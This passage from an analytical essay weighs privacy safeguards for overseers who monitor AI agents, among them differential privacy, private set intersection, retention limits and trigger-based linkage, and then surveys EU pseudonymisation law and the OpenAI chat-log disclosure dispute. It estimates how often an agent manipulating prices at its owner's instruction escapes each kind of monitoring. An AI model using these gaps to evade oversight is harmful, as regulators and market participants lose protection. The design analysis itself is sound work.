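Differential privacy suits counts. Suppose 40 principals sold futures in the same week that they withdrew an outage notice. One principal's entries can change this count by at most 1, so overseers can provide differential privacy by adding Laplace-distributed random noise with an average size of 1/ε, which is 2 when ε is 0.5. The published number will be within 6 of the true count 95% of the time.

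The privacy losses add up when overseers publish repeatedly. Thirteen weekly counts would bring the total ε to 6.5, and e^6.5 is about 665, which is very weak protection. To keep the total at 0.5 for the quarter, the overseers would have to make the noise 13 times as large, and each published count could easily be wrong by 50 or more.

An alarm that names one agent can't be both useful and differentially private. Suppose it names the foundry agent 90% of the time when the agent is manipulating prices, and stays silent the other 10%. Under the privacy guarantee, silence could be at most 1.65 times as likely if the agent's entries were innocent, or 16.5%. The alarm would therefore name the innocent agent at least 83.5% of the time. Releasing the agent's whole trail would break the guarantee even more plainly, because the result would depend almost entirely on one principal's entries.

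Researchers have accepted this limit in different ways. *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) calls outlier detection and privacy protection "intrinsically conflicting tasks" and reports statistics about unusual records instead of identifying them. *DPOAD* (2022) looks for anomalies, but under a relaxed definition of privacy that guarantees full protection for only a chosen percentage of the data. Innocent owners with unusual records might therefore not be fully protected.

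Counts with random noise added would hide the foundry agent among the other 40 principals, but they could still reveal a faulty product that made thousands of agents withdraw notices and sell futures in the same week. Overseers could learn this without building a linked file that an outsider could steal, although someone would still have to join the records securely to calculate the count.

### Private set intersection

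Private set intersection lets two bodies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024) proposes it for financial intelligence units, the agencies that investigate suspected money laundering. These units want to know where suspects bank without giving the banks a list of suspects. The paper adds that a network of these units in the European Union has offered a privacy-preserving way to share information about suspects for over a decade.

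One method uses the fact that raising a number to one power and then another gives the same result in either order. This example again uses arithmetic modulo 23, with small numbers standing for hashed identifiers. The futures regulator has flagged agents 4, 9 and 13 and picks the secret exponent 3. The body that runs the outage register has flagged agents 4 and 6 and picks the secret exponent 5.

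1. The regulator raises its numbers to the power 3 and sends the results: 18, 16 and 12.
2. The register's staff raise these to the power 5 and return 3, 6 and 18, in the same order.
3. They also raise their own numbers to the power 5 and send 12 and 2.
4. The regulator raises these to the power 3 and gets 3 and 8.

The number 3 appears in both final lists. The regulator knows that its own 3 came from agent 4, the foundry agent, so it has found the match. It doesn't learn that the register flagged agent 6, and the register's staff don't learn that the regulator flagged agents 9 and 13. With realistically large numbers, finding the exponents is impractical.

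The regulator does learn that the other list has two entries. *Private Set Intersection* (2019) calls hiding the lengths of the lists a challenging problem and does not try to solve it. A dishonest regulator could learn much more by putting every registered agent on its list, since the matches would then reveal every agent the register had flagged. An auditor would have to check that each list contained only agents that met an agreed test.

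Both bodies also need the same identifier for each agent. If their records use different codes, the registration office or a converter has to supply a temporary common code, or the services that know the agents' register numbers have to make the comparison.

Adding the electricity regulator requires a method designed for three parties. If the futures regulator compared its list with each of the others separately, it would learn which agents were on two lists but not the third. *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2020) makes this point using the example of a security agency, a border agency and an airline, and requires that the agency leading the search learn only which names are on all three lists.

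*Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016) adds outside supervision. It starts from an investigation in which the FBI looked for telephone numbers that appeared in three sets of cell-tower records. The proposed method keeps each number encrypted unless it is in every set. Several government agencies must take part, as with a divided opening key, and they can count the searches and limit how many people each warrant identifies.

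The foundry agent would escape if it was missing from even one list. If each overseer listed only agents that had done something suspicious in its own domain, the agent would probably be on none.

### Fewer copies, fewer fields, less time

Overseers can also leave the records where they are and let analysts submit questions. A supervisor could approve each question, and the analyst would receive an answer instead of a copy of the data, so there would be no linked file on the analyst's computer to steal. The combined answers could still identify a principal, because 24 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one of 10 million. The supervisor therefore has to limit the number of questions about each agent as well as review each one. The main drawback is that analysts who can't browse the records will miss patterns they didn't think to ask about.

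Removing a field helps most when it reveals a lot about the owner and little about the plan. The foundry owner's instructions are such a field, because the futures regulator can find the suspicious sequence from trades, schedules and notices alone. The service could hold the instructions until an investigator needed them. Rounding times to the day would preserve the order of events from Monday to Friday, but it would hide a plan that an agent completed within a day. The remaining fields could still identify the owner, since a few dated purchases single out most people.

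Keeping records for a short time limits how much a thief can take in one breach. But if overseers delete records after 30 days, they will never see more than a third of the 90-day plan at once. They need to keep records for as long as the longest plan they hope to find, plus the time it takes them to notice it. CAT will keep most of its records for three years, which would be ample for this plan. As a compromise, overseers could keep full records for 30 days and then only the date, size and direction of each trade or change of schedule.

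Designers of vehicle systems haven't settled this question either. Cars store one another's certificates to check messages. Yoshizawa et al. note that the European standard doesn't specify when to delete these certificates or whether to keep them for investigating accidents.

### Linking only after a trigger

The strictest safeguard is to keep each domain's records separate until overseers have a reason to link them. In the certificate system for cars, the authorities likewise compare certificates only after other cars have reported misbehaviour. Brecht and colleagues give the example of a car that reports its position as three metres to one side of where it is. Oncoming cars receive false warnings and can report them.

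No such warning would expose the foundry agent. If each domain's acts look innocent, nothing in any domain sets off the trigger.

This objection is serious because, if a manipulator's acts look no more suspicious than anyone else's, the alarms do no better than choosing agents at random, however sensitive they are. Suppose the alarm in each of the three domains flags 1% of innocent agents, and the alarms are independent. At least one alarm will then flag about 3% of manipulators, and about 97% will escape. If overseers made the alarms sensitive enough for each to flag 20% of agents, they would catch about 49% of manipulators but also link the records of about 49% of innocent agents.

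A trigger can still work if it doesn't depend on one agent's behaviour in one domain. An unexplained rise and fall in the price of regional futures could justify linking the records of, say, the 300 agents that traded them, instead of all 10 million. This would probably catch the five-day plan and perhaps the end of the 90-day one, from which investigators could work backwards. It would miss a plan that changed prices too slowly to stand out, or one that never affected a public price, such as claiming for the same loss from several insurers.

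Private set intersection is another option if the lists are broad rather than limited to suspects. The futures regulator could list all 5,000 agents that bought and sold the regional contract within a week. The electricity regulator could list the 20,000 that moved power use into the peak and back, and the register's staff could list the 1,000 that withdrew a notice. If membership of the lists were independent, the chance that at least one of the 10 million agents appeared on all three would be about one in a thousand. Foundries with generators are more likely than other firms to be on each list, so a few innocent ones would probably match, but investigators could examine them individually. However, somebody has to imagine the plan before the regulators and the register's staff can draw up the lists.

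A lottery requires no such foresight. If overseers linked the records of a random 1% of agents each week, a manipulator who repeated the five-day plan every week would have a 41% chance of being sampled at least once in a year. For the 90-day plan, overseers would have to follow each sampled agent for a quarter, and the chance would fall to 4%. The lottery would also expose innocent owners, though far fewer than permanently linking every agent's records would.

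For market manipulation, a sensible arrangement would combine price triggers, regular searches of broad lists, and a small lottery to look for plans nobody had anticipated. In the table, "proof" includes results that follow directly from a definition, and "judgement" includes calculations based on invented figures.

| Safeguard | Protection gained | Detection lost |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly codes that nobody is authorised to rejoin | Moderate: a simulated listener still followed about 71% of cars that changed code out of sight (measurement) | Most plans longer than a week (judgement) |
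| Weekly codes with two linkage authorities | No single authority can link the codes (judgement, based on the design) | Little, if the authorities can release old seeds (judgement) |
| k-anonymity | At least k − 1 others share each published record (proof) | The order of events within a blurred period, and most long plans (judgement) |
| Differential privacy | A limit on how much any result depends on one principal (proof) | Any plan by a single agent; widespread faults remain visible (proof for the first, judgement for the second) |
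| Private set intersection | Overseers who follow the steps learn only the matches and the lengths of the lists (proof, under standard assumptions) | Plans by agents missing from any list (proof) |
| Supervised queries | No linked file for an analyst to copy or lose (judgement) | Patterns nobody asks about (judgement) |
| Removing owners' instructions | Less text for a language model to search (measurement, on interviews) | Evidence of what the owner intended, until someone requests it (judgement) |
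| Deleting records after 30 days | One theft yields at most 30 days of records (proof) | At least two-thirds of a 90-day plan at any moment (proof) |
| Linking after an alarm in one domain | About 97% of innocent agents stay unlinked (judgement) | About 97% of plans whose separate acts all look innocent (judgement) |
| Linking after an unexplained price change | Only agents that traded the contract lose protection (judgement) | Slow plans and those that affect no public price (judgement) |
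| Linking a random 1% each week | 99% of agents stay unlinked in any week (proof) | 59% of manipulators who repeat a five-day plan for a year (judgement) |

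## How data-protection law treats coded records

Some of these safeguards are legal duties, but only if the coded records count as personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires anyone who handles personal data to have a legal basis for doing so, keep the data secure, and delete them when they are no longer needed. These duties wouldn't stop overseers from linking agents' records, because a statute can authorise the linkage, but they would limit what overseers may do with the linked records.

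### The European test

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable "natural person", meaning a human being and not a company. It defines pseudonymisation as processing personal data so that nobody can attribute them to a specific person without additional information. Whoever holds that information must store it separately and protect it. For the foundry agent's codes, the additional information is the vault or the secret key. If the linked file quotes a notice about "the Mill Lane foundry", however, the records probably don't count as pseudonymised, because a reader can trace them to the owner without the vault or the key.

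Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that the data holder or someone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them. Relevant factors include the cost, the time needed and the technology available when the data is processed, so the answer can change even if the records stay the same. As language models make tracing easier, instructions that were hard to trace to a person when an overseer collected them may later become personal data.

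### The judgment on the bank's investors

The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this test to coded records in a case about a failed bank. In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, ordered the sale of Banco Popular and wiped out its investors' holdings. It later invited the investors to comment on whether they should be compensated. The SRB's system gave each comment a random 33-digit code, and in June 2019 it sent 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte for assessment. Only the SRB could use the codes to identify who wrote each comment.

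Investors complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, found that the SRB had broken the law. A lower court annulled that decision in 2023, and the EDPS appealed. The Court of Justice set aside the lower court's judgment on 4 September 2025, in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board*. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the court held that that regulation's definition of personal data is essentially identical to the GDPR's and must have the same meaning.

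The court decided three points, the first of which was that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. For the same reason, the foundry owner's written instructions to the agent would often relate to the owner.

The court also held that coded data need not be personal data "in all cases and for every person". The comments were personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, but only if Deloitte could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters in some other way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information. The court did not have to decide whether Deloitte met these conditions.

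The EDPS had argued that coded data remain personal for everyone as long as a key exists. Its supporters warned that otherwise a recipient without the key could publish the data or send them abroad without restriction. The court replied that such data count as personal again if the recipient passes them to someone who has reasonable means of identifying the people.

Finally, the court held that the SRB had to inform investors of the possible recipients of their comments when it collected them. The SRB could identify who had written the comments at that point, so it didn't matter whether Deloitte could do so later. The SRB therefore lost on this point, even though the court had accepted its main argument about coded data. The case went back to the lower court, which still has to consider the SRB's claim that the EDPS violated its right to good administration.

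### Three parties in the electricity example

The foundry agent's codes are personal data for the registration office because it holds the key. When the office registers owners, it must tell them which kinds of bodies will receive information about them. It does not have to list public authorities that receive data in a "particular inquiry". That exception would probably cover a regulator that asked about one suspected manipulator, but the nightly linkage of everyone's records would be hard to describe as a particular inquiry.

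Suppose the futures regulator holds only codes and has no way to obtain the key. Its records of a purchase and sale that thousands of people could have made may not be personal data for the regulator. But if it links those records to the public outage notice, it can identify the owner. By the court's reasoning, linkage alone could therefore bring records under the GDPR.

It would be unwise to rely on a ban on tracing owners to take coded records outside data-protection law. The CJEU has held that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it and the risk of identification is in reality insignificant, but an analyst could break this ban with a phone. It would also be perverse if forbidding analysts to identify owners removed the owners' other protections.

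Coded records are personal data, however, for an overseer that can legally demand the key. The court cited its 2016 judgment in *Breyer*, on a website operator's records of visitors' internet addresses, for the principle that data are personal if their holder has legal means of getting the identifying information from someone else. If the futures regulator could order the registration office to name an owner, as the SEC can order a broker to name a customer, the records would be personal data even if the regulator never used this power. Requiring a court's approval would probably not change this, because the operator in *Breyer* could get the names only through the authorities, for example after a cyberattack.

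A regulator also cannot avoid the GDPR by keeping the key from its analysts if another of its departments holds it. The SRB staff who read the comments had no access to the key, yet the court treated the comments as personal data for the SRB as a whole. Most overseers that can open records should therefore assume that the GDPR applies to them.

### Companies, sole traders and employees

Because the foundry's owner is a sole trader, the agent's trades, furnace schedules and notices all relate to a human being. If the owner turned the business into a company, many of these records would relate only to the company and fall outside the GDPR. They would be just as useful to a competitor, so the company would have to rely on other protections, such as a regulator's duty to keep business secrets confidential.

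Records of a company's agent can still contain personal data about the company's staff. If a shift manager tells the agent to move Tuesday's melting to the evening, the instruction relates to the manager as well as the company, and a series of such instructions shows when the manager works. If a company has one owner and no employees, its furnace hours would reveal much the same about the owner as a sole trader's would.

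A code doesn't show whether it stands for a company or a person. The registration office could mark the codes of companies, but an attacker looking for a sole trader could then ignore those codes. It would be simpler for overseers to treat every linked record as personal data.

### The Board's guidelines

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data-protection authorities, adopted its *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025) on 16 January 2025, almost eight months before the judgment. *EDPB at a glance* (2025), a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that organisations should replace or delete identifiers, depending on the purpose, and separately store whatever could reverse the codes. The guidelines use the term "pseudonymisation domain" for the setting in which nobody should be able to tell whom the records concern. For the foundry agent,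 that setting could include the analysts at all three overseers, which would make it broader than one overseer's domain.

The Board takes a stricter view of coded data than the court later did. According to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025), the Board considers coded data to be personal data if additional information could link them to an individual. The court's judgment takes precedence where it conflicts with the Board's view. Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB advises on pseudonymisation for GDPR compliance* (2025) criticises the guidelines for leaving open how organisations should assess in practice whether their pseudonymisation is effective. The public consultation on the guidelines has closed, but it is unclear whether the Board has adopted a final version.

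### The proposal to change the definition

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Under its new definition of personal data, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. The definition resembles the judgment, but adds that the information would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. An overseer holding only codes could then find it easier to pass records to another overseer that could identify the people behind them.

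In a joint opinion in February 2026, the data-protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject the new definition, arguing that it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data and did not follow the court's case law (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

National governments also resisted. A draft from the Council, where they negotiate EU laws, dropped the definition on 20 February, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). The draft also removed the Commission's proposed powers to make rules on pseudonymisation, as the digital rights group EDRi notes in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A compromise text of 21 May still left out the definition, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

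Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting the European Parliament's position, also opposes changing the definition (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). In early July, governments had not yet agreed on the whole package. The change now looks unlikely, and until lawmakers adopt one, the existing definition and the court's interpretation of it apply.

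### Hashing under American consumer law

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead people about privacy. On 24 July 2024 it published *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* on its technology blog. Klie (2024), in *Hashing Doesn't Make Data Anonymous, FTC Rules*, quotes the FTC's test that data are anonymous only if they can "never be associated back to a person".

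The FTC objects to hashing partly because a hash that stays the same can be used to follow a person or device over time, even if nobody reverses it. JD Supra's *Hashing doesn't mean de-identifying* also mentions the FTC's case against BetterHelp, an online counselling company, in which the recipient of hashed email addresses could recover the originals.

The blog post warns companies which claims the FTC may treat as deceptive. It is not a binding rule, despite Klie's headline, and it does not forbid companies to use hashes. Its test is stricter than the European one because "never" leaves no room for arguments about cost or effort. Even a token from a well-guarded vault would fail it. A company that supplied the foundry agent's codes should therefore call them pseudonymous, not anonymous.

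### Twenty million chat logs

American courts can order the disclosure of coded records even when they acknowledge a privacy risk. The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and want its logs to show whether ChatGPT reproduced their articles. The two sides agreed on a sample of 20 million conversations, from which OpenAI would remove identifying details, but disagreed about whether the publishers should get the whole sample or only the relevant conversations. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample on 7 November 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025).

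In a brief asking for the order to be set aside, OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the publishers' articles. The publishers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% were relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI offered to find these with search terms. It argued that people tell ChatGPT about their finances, relationships and immigration status, and that removing identifiers does not guarantee anonymity. It gave the example of Thelma Arnold, whom two Times reporters had identified from her AOL searches.

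OpenAI also relied on a 2010 appeal ruling that stopped the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped conversations because the lower court had not limited disclosure to the relevant ones. The appeal court did not think a protective order, which restricts who may see evidence, was enough.

The publishers objected that negotiating search terms would reveal their lawyers' strategy. Conversations that did not reproduce the publishers' articles could also matter to OpenAI's fair use defence, which relies on the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence.

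Wang refused to reconsider on 2 December, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. Mondaq's *OpenAI loses privacy gambit* (2026) reports that Stein called users' privacy interests "sincere" but found that the limited size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order were adequate safeguards. He distinguished the wiretap case because ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI.

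Stein had to decide only whether Wang's orders were clearly wrong or contrary to law, so his ruling is not a finding that nobody could identify the users. Mondaq reports no test of whether anyone could.

The parties then disputed how much OpenAI should remove from the logs. On 15 January Wang called the extent of its redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told it to redo them and remove less, according to *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026). In March she ordered it to produce another 88 million logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

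OpenAI says it has complied with the order for the 20 million conversations. In July, The New York Times asked the court to penalise the company, alleging among other things that it had redacted the logs until they were "unusable" (*NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI disputes this. The copyright case was still awaiting a ruling on 2 November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

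Linked agent records could attract similar demands. A trader who overpaid for futures on Thursday might sue and ask for the coded records of every agent that traded the contract that week. A judge might allow the disclosure because the records are coded, although the outage notice would still identify the foundry. A protective order would limit who could read the records, but more people would have copies than the overseers had planned. Legislators who authorise linkage could prevent this by barring linked files from private lawsuits, while still letting the trader seek the relevant records from the exchange.
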